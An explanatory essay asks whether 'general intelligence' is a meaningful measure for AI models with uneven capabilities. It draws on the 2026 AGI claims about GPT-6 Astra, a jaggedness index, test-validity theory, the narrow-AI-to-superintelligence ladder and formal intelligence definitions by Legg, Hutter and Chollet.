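# Is general intelligence still a valid yardstick for AI models with uneven capabilities?

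## What a yardstick of intelligence is and when it is valid

In AI research, general intelligence means ability across many kinds of mental task. Psychologists developed the idea for people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. AI researchers adopted it as both a goal and a measure of progress, by which a system is more advanced the more human mental tasks it can do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit this measure badly because they do expert work on some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. It is therefore not obvious what anyone could learn from a single word or number for their intelligence.

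The question became a public dispute in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Brockman's personal view was "I do think we're there", but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied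 that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

Neither executive named a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman did concede that people have their own definitions of AGI, and he predicted that a model from around this time would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He may well be right about what people will think, but his prediction gives a sceptic nothing to check, because each person sets the threshold privately.

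A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The Society runs a conference and a journal on the subject. The tests include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation; Steve Wozniak's proposal that a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The Society had evidence on the Imitation Game only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions.

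The Society also noticed that it is easy to mistake the combined achievements of several systems for evidence of one general system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

### The vocabulary

In this field, a model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings (about 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3). Pretraining sets their values. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, developers feed the network text with the last word missing, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a separate program adjusts the settings to make the actual word more probable. After training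 on enough web pages and books, the network can continue almost any text. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on examples of a particular task or field, such as medical questions with their answers, and can produce a specialist model. A general model is one that a company offers for many tasks without training it separately for each.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question, while in few-shot testing it also includes a few worked examples. Neither method changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which trains a specialist model on the task itself. A general model tested zero-shot has, at least in principle, had no training on the task.

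Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, would be far beyond people in most or all tasks. AGI usually refers to something between the two, but definitions differ on which people and which tasks count. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems from 0 to 100% with test batteries that psychologists wrote for people. A program that outperformed people at most paid work but needed a thousand practice rounds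 to learn a new card game would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

### Jaggedness, and how to measure it

The word "jagged" entered the discussion in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a study of management consultants working with GPT-4. They meant that AI can do one task well and another badly, even when the two seem equally difficult. In a 2024 post about "jagged intelligence", Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word to the models themselves, which solve complex mathematical problems but fail at very simple ones.

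Turning the image into a quantity takes two steps. A capability profile lists a model's results task by task, without merging them. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, then compare each result with human performance on the same task. They take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread:

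z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind cap each z, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't dominate the others. Their jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values. A model has a J of 0 if it beats people by the same margin everywhere or trails them by the same margin everywhere. The baseline is a group because individual people have uneven skills too.

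Morris and colleagues illustrate J with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, and J fell to 0.91. The numbers are only an illustration, since two tasks are far too few to judge either model. A model's jaggedness also depends on which people it is compared with. The mathematics baseline consists of experts, and the puzzle baseline does not. If average adults replaced the experts, the model's mathematics score would be further above the human average and J would rise, even though the model had not changed.

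The example also shows how quickly a weakness can disappear. Gemini went from below the human average on the puzzles to above it in one model generation, so any claim about what AI cannot do needs a date. As of September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that extends to research mathematics. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks to carry out from a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of practical work. This profile is uneven, but whether it is jagged depends on how people would do on the same items. The 41.4% score alone does not show that, because most people would also do poorly on a hard enough test.

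ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar games, has a human baseline. People can solve all of the games, while Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The record of earlier models supports him, but this is still a prediction. The scores above are evidence that Astra's abilities are uneven, but not that it fails at anything trivial.

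### Validity belongs to a use

In test theory, a score is valid only for a particular use. A written driving test, for example, measures knowledge of the rules of the road, so the same score can be a sensible basis for deciding who may begin lessons in traffic and a poor one for deciding who can park. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies in education and psychology published jointly in 2014, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. On this view, whether an intelligence test is valid depends on what its scores will be used for.

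Intelligence adds a difficulty because nobody can observe it directly and no single outcome defines it. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, proposed that a tester must state a theory that connects the construct to things people can observe, derive predictions and check them. A correct prediction supports the test and the theory together, while a failed one shows that something is wrong with at least one of them but not which. These results raise or lower the test's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure.

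AI benchmarks mostly skip the theory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about a capability, although developers present it as a direct reading. The usual practice of averaging right answers quietly assumes classical test theory, a model from the early twentieth century on which

φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε an error that averages out to zero and has nothing to do with ability. For people this is tolerable. A tired candidate slips on one item, guesses luckily on another, and over many items the accidents cancel. Jo and Wilson's objection is that language models do not err in this way. Their answers shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings of the software and the surrounding context, so the equation for a single item i needs more terms:

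φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here s stands for the effect of the wording x, r for that of the settings h, and g for that of the context c. If every item on a benchmark comes in one wording, and every run uses one setting, a longer test will not cancel these effects. For example, Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as the remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, all the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Those models are old, and the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. But the 37-point gap between Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 has a similar cause, a difference in how the testers let the model carry its earlier reasoning forward.

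The *Standards* list several kinds of evidence that can support a given use of a test. One is coverage, or whether the test samples the right tasks. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and has its own benchmark of such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the company left GDPval out of the Astra launch materials. The evidence closest to OpenAI's own definition was therefore missing when its president said the definition had probably been met, though the omission does not count against Astra's other results.

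Another kind of evidence for validity is internal structure. If a single ability underlies a set of scores, models that do well on one part should tend to do well on the others. A total that combines unrelated parts doesn't describe performance on any of them. Even when scores on the parts are correlated, they may predict nothing outside the test. Mitchell thinks benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world. Morris and colleagues, more cautiously, hold that until research validates cognitive tests for AI, users and policymakers will struggle to tell whether a peak or valley on such a test means anything in practice.

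Validity also depends on the consequences of using a score. A firm that hands over a whole job to a model because of its high average score will run into the weaknesses that the average hid. Under the *Standards*, validity also depends on how the test-taker arrives at the answers. Mitchell gives the example of a neural network whose accuracy in classifying skin lesions could not reveal that it relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

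### Four things people do with "general intelligence"

A modest use of a yardstick is to rank models. A buyer who wants to know which of two models is better overall doesn't need a theory of the mind, only a set of tasks that resembles the buyer's own and weights that reflect their importance. When capabilities are uneven, which model counts as "more intelligent" can depend on the weights as much as on the models. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in office work, and a rival scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, the rival wins by 67.5 to 65. If mathematics counts three times as much as office work, the first model wins by 77.5 to 68.75.

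A more ambitious use of general intelligence is to explain the scores. It is then supposed to be something in the model that produces good results on many tasks, and even a stable ranking does not establish that. Jo and Wilson describe a rival account, the cognitive diagnostic model, which treats capability as a list of separate skills that a test-taker has or lacks. An item requires every relevant skill in one version of the model, while in another any one of them is enough, so a strong skill can make up for a missing one. *A Definition of AGI* tests abilities separately because a system may compensate in this way on broad tasks. Two models with equal totals could have very different skills, and a single factor would then summarize their results without causing them.

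Comparing a model with a human baseline relies on assumptions that test-writers never had to state. The writers of a bar exam, for example, could assume that no candidate had memorised a large part of the internet. Mitchell argues that when such an assumption fails, a score may not predict the same things about a model as it does about a person. Equal scores then do not show that the model and the person have equal abilities.

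Brockman and Huang were using the phrase to mark a threshold. That requires everything a comparison with people requires, plus a cut-off and a rule for combining the results. An average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, while a capability floor counts only the level a system reaches on its weakest ability in a stated set. Marcus and Brundage's standard of eight tasks out of ten falls somewhere between the two. These rules all give about the same answer for a system with even abilities, but for a jagged one the choice of rule can decide the verdict. Two people who agree on every score may therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, without either making a mistake.

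## The ladder from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence

The idea of AGI as a threshold is part of a larger picture in which AI advances from narrow AI to AGI and then to superintelligence. Writers developed this picture over about fifty years, and some of them doubted that AGI mattered as a stage.

### The texts behind the ladder

Superintelligence was the first of the three levels to be defined. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good, a British statistician, called this an "intelligence explosion".

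Good had little interest in a machine with only human-level intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building one, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, a passage Vernor Vinge quoted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

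The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud argued that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because the machine would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. In practice, he expected AI to skip the middle stage between narrow AI and superintelligence, developing "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

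Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, popularized the term "AGI". Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the connection with the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He disliked "general" because he thought no real system would ever be totally general, a point Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis later debated in public. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the definitions, quotes his loose definition of AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve new ones. He was contrasting such systems with programs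 that did one thing, and his definition does not mention human-level ability.

Ideas about how far apart the rungs are come mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he objected that people imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that the two would be almost the same point on a line that covered all possible minds, so an AI improving from below would look stupid for a long time and then pass both almost at once.

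In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom redrew Yudkowsky's line and wrote that AI would probably pass human level without slowing down. Sun notes that, for surveys of AI experts, Bostrom defined human-level AI as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. A superintelligence would far outperform people in almost every field.

Tim Urban's long post on the blog *Wait But Why* (2015) popularized these ideas, with three named levels and cartoons. In one of its scenarios, a machine reaches the understanding of a four-year-old, produces a unified theory of physics within the hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

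For AI to climb such a ladder in order and on a predictable schedule, five things have to be true: intelligence is a single quantity, people occupy a narrow band of it, a system's abilities rise together, general competence comes before superhuman skill, and a system that reaches human level soon surpasses it.

### One quantity, with people in a narrow band

Urban's figure of 170,000 only makes sense if intelligence has a zero and equal units, as length does. Psychologists have no such scale. An IQ score gives a person's position among other people, with the average fixed at 100, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70. The g factor also summarises differences between people, so it can't measure the distance from a person to an ant or a chess program.

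In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson parodied the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He imagined someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, until the whole world is much better. Nobody fears this, because "better" summarizes many improvements that people have to make separately. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is the same kind of word.

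The parody works against the assumption that intelligence is a single thing that can be increased, but it doesn't show that general improvements are impossible. A faster chip, or a training method that needs less data, can raise a model's scores on many unrelated tasks, while nothing comparable makes a person healthier, richer and better organised at once. Researchers have to measure how far any one improvement raises performance across tasks.

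Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, went further in a 2017 article, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns beats people on one of them. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea. That conclusion is too strong, even though intelligence does have many dimensions. A system that beats people on every dimension, as Good's 1965 definition requires, is ahead of them however the dimensions are weighted. The ranking depends on the weights only when each side is ahead on some dimensions. Kelly's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for AGI than for superintelligence, because a machine near human level will almost certainly be ahead on some abilities and behind on others.

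Yudkowsky's narrow band is easier to test, at least for one skill at a time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses the board game Go as evidence. According to the essay, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. But professionals are only the top of the human range. A chess program first played in a human tournament in 1967, at about the level of a weak club player, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later. How wide the band looks depends on the skill, which people are counted, and how fast the technology is improving at the time.

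Even the position of the band is uncertain, because people rarely think without help from other people or tools. A commenter on the forum post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* asks when humans became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, since people then lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since no single person with a notepad could produce a working plan. People who argue about AGI differ in the same way, without saying so. Some count what a model does with good tools, some what it could do in an ideal setting, and some what it does by itself. Changing the software around Astra made a difference of 37 percentage points to its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

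### Abilities that rise together

Vague definitions of AGI once seemed harmless, according to Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. If AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, or through the school grades as some people have described the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, one system might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Because progress has been jagged, the definitions are met at different times.

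Suppose human level is 100 on each of five tasks. An uneven AI starts with scores of 170, 110, 80, 50 and 10, which average 84, while an even AI starts at 84 on all five. Both gain 10 points a year on every task.

| Rule for "human level" | Uneven AI | Even AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 on three of the five tasks | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 on four of the five tasks | 5 years | 1.6 years |
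| 100 on all five tasks | 9 years | 1.6 years |

The two systems have the same average score today and on every later day. Disputing the definition of AGI is pointless for the even system, because every rule gives the same date. For the uneven system, the choice of rule changes the date by more than seven years, and by the time its weakest score reaches 100, its best has reached 260.

The size of the delay has a simple formula. If every score rises by r points a year, the time between the average reaching human level and the weakest ability reaching it is

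delay = (average score − lowest score) / r

which here is (84 − 10) / 10, or 7.4 years. In an even system the average and the lowest score are equal, so the delay is zero. Anyone who forecasts a single date for AGI without giving a rule is assuming that this delay is short. That could be true of a jagged system too, if progress is quick enough: at 50 points a year, the delay would shrink to about a year and a half.

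Assuming equal gains on every task is an unrealistic simplification, and changing it changes the results. If the weakest ability did not improve at all, the average would still reach 100 after two years, but the system would never reach human level on all five tasks. If developers concentrated on the two weakest abilities and doubled the rate at which those abilities improve, the system would score at least 100 on all five tasks after four and a half years.

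Morris and colleagues found something like the second case when they compared two Gemini models. The newer one gained most on the puzzles that the older one had done badly on. Other weaknesses have been more persistent. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd judged the systems of the time superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Lists like his go out of date quickly, but a person with the first two abilities could nearly always manage longer projects too, which is probably why the assumption felt so natural. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* similarly observes that definitions of AGI that go together in people turned out to be much easier to separate in machines. It adds that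 people also have uneven abilities but don't notice because they use themselves as the baseline.

### Superhuman skill before general competence

A narrow system can be superhuman, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, but the ladder requires a broad system to match people at everything before it far exceeds them at anything. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, explained years before the current models why this is unlikely. An AI's abilities will reach human level at different times, so by the time the last one does, the others will already have passed it, some long before. The first AI to match people at everything would therefore already be superhuman at most things. In the five-task example, this is the year-nine system, which scores 260, 200, 170, 140 and 100.

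An uneven system can even count as superintelligent before it counts as AGI. If a score of 150 marks superintelligence, the uneven AI's average reaches that mark after 6.6 years, and it scores 150 on three of the five tasks after 7 years. It does not reach human level on all five until year 9. Someone who defined superintelligence by most tasks and AGI by all of them would therefore have to date superintelligence two years before AGI. Bostrom's pair of definitions avoids this result, because a machine that far outperforms people in almost every field can presumably do most of their jobs. But the result can still occur when people take the two definitions from different authors, and the common phrase "most or all tasks" allows either reading.

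The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better than the ladder. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggle to run a business. Good had expected some unevenness on the way to ultraintelligence. He thought that until it arrived, the best intellectual work would come from close partnerships in which the machine supplied speed and accuracy and the person supplied imagination. He was right about the partnerships, but that division of labour looks less secure now that a machine can find a new proof.

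### How long a system stays at human level

Bensinger and colleagues still hold that human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. They argue from history that once computers can do a task at all, they generally come to do it far better, faster and on a larger scale than people. Gubrud's point about copying supports them. If a system were as able as one good engineer, no company of engineers could match it once its owners ran a million copies. This argument is strong, but it applies to each skill separately and does not depend on the system being general.

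Good's feedback loop is a different argument. Bostrom gave it a compact form in *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and R the difficulty of improving it further. If the system does the work itself, O grows with I, and intelligence grows exponentially as long as R stays constant. If R also rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements run out, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear. Which of these happens is an empirical question about AI research that no definition can settle. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's argument and examines what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its own intelligence, which it treats as an open problem.

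For a jagged system, I in the equation must measure the mix of skills that AI research needs rather than an average over many tasks, because skill at poetry or bookkeeping doesn't help design better AI. Suppose research needs only the two strongest abilities in the five-task example. Then the loop could begin today, when the system's average is 84 and its weakest score is 10. If research needs the four strongest, the loop begins in year five, when the average has reached 134 and the weakest score is still 60. Neither date is when the system reaches AGI under the average rule or the all-tasks rule.

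Good's own argument therefore holds up better than Urban's version if AGI is removed as the middle step. A machine could set off an intelligence explosion without being general, or could be better than people at most things and fail to set one off because it lacked one necessary skill. Hanson's objection is still relevant, since AI research may itself consist of many skills that improve separately.

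AI's abilities might also improve quickly but affect society slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that the meaningful impacts of AI will depend on its gradual spread through society (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Their claim about impacts could be true even if laboratories took AI from human level to far beyond it in a month.

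### Whether AGI is already here

If generality and level of skill are separate, a system can be general without being very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University drew this conclusion in a 2023 *Noema* essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), "We got AGI when we started to have language". The first large language models could barely put a paragraph together but were general, unlike a calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

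Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is an unusual task. To do it well, a network has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar, and users can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate the two so cleanly. They can also call on other programs where they are weak, although the generality then belongs to the whole system and not to the language model alone.

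The novelist Robin Sloan reached the same verdict in January 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He pointed out that developers had trained every earlier landmark system, including the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, for a particular purpose. He argued that language models ended that pattern, so "generality has been achieved". A participant in the forum debate *AGI is Here* also contrasted general AI with narrow AI, but defined narrow AI as AI that does some things as well as a human but not others. By that definition, any jagged model would be narrow, no matter how many subjects it covers.

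Separating generality from level of performance is right for calculators and explains why ChatGPT seemed so different from a chess program. However, the two cannot be completely independent, because a system that accepts every request and fails at most of them only appears general. Counting the tasks a system does well requires a standard for doing them well. The uneven AI in the example is competent at four of the five tasks if the standard is 50 and at two if it is 100. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use a low standard, which is defensible for distinguishing language models from spam filters but a poor guide to what people can safely delegate to language models.

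Some founders of the AGI movement use higher standards. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason much better. This standard is about efficiency, so a model could score 100% on every existing test of knowledge without meeting it. It is also an odd standard for AGI, because a system that learns and reasons much better than people sounds more like superintelligence.

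Goertzel's objection is based on his own use of Astra, which he says does only what he could do himself, just faster, and lacks a creative spark. But a machine that does what an experienced AI researcher can do, and faster, would meet many definitions of human-level AI. His objection holds only if creativity is a separate requirement, and one user's impression is weak evidence about Astra's creativity. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't refute him either, because an internal model stronger than Astra found it. Goertzel also calls human level "an arbitrary point".

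Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel disagree little about what the models can do. Agüera y Arcas judges them by the range of things people can ask them to do, Bach by how efficiently they learn, and Goertzel by whether they create anything new. In people these traits usually occur together to some degree, so nobody had to decide which of them "general intelligence" meant.

### A blurred destination

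Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single definition at its centre. This did no harm in the early 2000s, when AI systems read postcodes or detected credit-card fraud, because all the meanings of AGI were far off and in about the same direction. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one speaker may mean a current chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third an artificial copy of the human mind. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was a decade or more away.

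Toner dates the failure of the term "AGI" to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and she would replace it with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research. She thinks "superintelligence" can still serve as a rough pointer because it describes something far beyond current AI, even if it could arrive soon. The word may not stay useful for long, since the response to her in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* contends that superintelligence is already close in fields where a computer can check the answers. In the five-task example, the year-seven system scores 150 or more on three tasks and 80 on another, and people will presumably disagree about whether to call it superintelligent, just as they now disagree about AGI.

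Geoffrey Irving, whom Tom Reed introduces as a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, replied to this line of criticism in June 2026. He argued that a destination that blurs as one approaches it may still have been a meaningful direction to travel in. *AGI considered harmful*, a forum post that attacks the term, contains an example that supports him. Machines outperformed people at lifting, weaving and digging at different times, so it makes no sense to ask for the date on which they did so at mechanical tasks in general. But machines did overtake people, and someone who had predicted this in 1750 would have been right about what mattered.

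Irving's reply holds as long as improvement is broad, because the direction is then clear even when the scores are very uneven. In the five-task example, every score of the uneven AI rises each year, so it moves towards human level under every rule in the table, and the choice of rule affects only when it arrives. If a new version gained 30 points on one task and lost 20 on another, whether it had moved forward at all would depend on the weights.

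Toner could agree with much of this, since she also thinks the word once indicated a direction. They differ on how it can still be used. A direction is enough to say that AI has a long way to go beyond present systems, but a forecast or a contract needs a date, and for a jagged system the date depends on the rule chosen.

The philosopher Williams (2026) draws a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He considers the belief that AI will soon automate its own development, become superintelligent and transform the world, and observes that each part combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone can therefore accept that AI is heading towards outperforming people at nearly everything while rejecting every date proposed for AGI or superintelligence.

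## Formal definitions of general intelligence applied to uneven performers

A mathematical definition of intelligence has to specify which tasks count and how to combine the scores, while people arguing about AGI in ordinary language can leave both choices unstated. This makes mathematical definitions easy to test by applying the formula to an uneven set of scores and checking the result.

### Success in every computable environment

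In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) sought a definition that would fit people, dogs, flies and computer programs alike. They took from experts' informal definitions the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve its goals in many different environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and numerical rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, but an intelligent agent would notice biased coins and change its guess.

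Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the agent's success in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of K(μ) halves the environment's weight.

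Legg and Hutter weight environments according to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider 10 the intelligent answer, so they give simple environments more weight, and agents that expect simplicity do well on average.

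The formula sensibly gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, and chess is only one environment, with a tiny weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

The universal intelligence measure handles jagged systems less well. It weights an environment with a complexity of K bits by 2^(−K). Suppose two agents perform identically except in one 10-bit environment and two 11-bit environments. The first agent earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two, and the second does the reverse. Their scores are equal because 2 × 2^(−11) = 2^(−10). Unevenness among complex tasks hardly affects the score. Total failure in a single 30-bit environment lowers an agent's score only as much as losing about a millionth of the reward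 in a 10-bit one, and a description of a hospital or a tax code would take far more than 30 bits.

Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score highly on Υ, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises Υ, because AIXI lacks the knowledge about Earth that other agents start with. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but a passenger doesn't care about those.

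A deeper problem is that K depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can almost entirely determine an agent's score. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none, and this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. An agent therefore scores above 0.999 if its first action is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong, regardless of its other abilities. Similar constructions can bring any computable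 agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score, and can bring AIXI close to the bottom. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural. A natural reference machine would solve the problem, but the one serious search they describe failed. They also considered allowing only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. This choice affects the score of an agent with uneven abilities in the same way that a buyer's weights on mathematics and office work affect a comparison of two models.

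Some critics reject the weighting whichever reference machine is used. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but objects to the appeal to Occam's razor. Υ also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg himself conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), written with Veness, that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

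### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thought that adding up success was the wrong approach, because developers can buy success. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become good at any task they choose in advance. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills:

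I = average over tasks T of [ ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ p(C) · GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

The average covers a stated set of tasks, called the scope. For each task, θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω(T) is the value the tester places on reaching that level. C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. P(T) measures how much of a solution the system contained before training, and E(T, C) measures how much relevant new information it received during training. GD(T, C), the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a solution still missing given both the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

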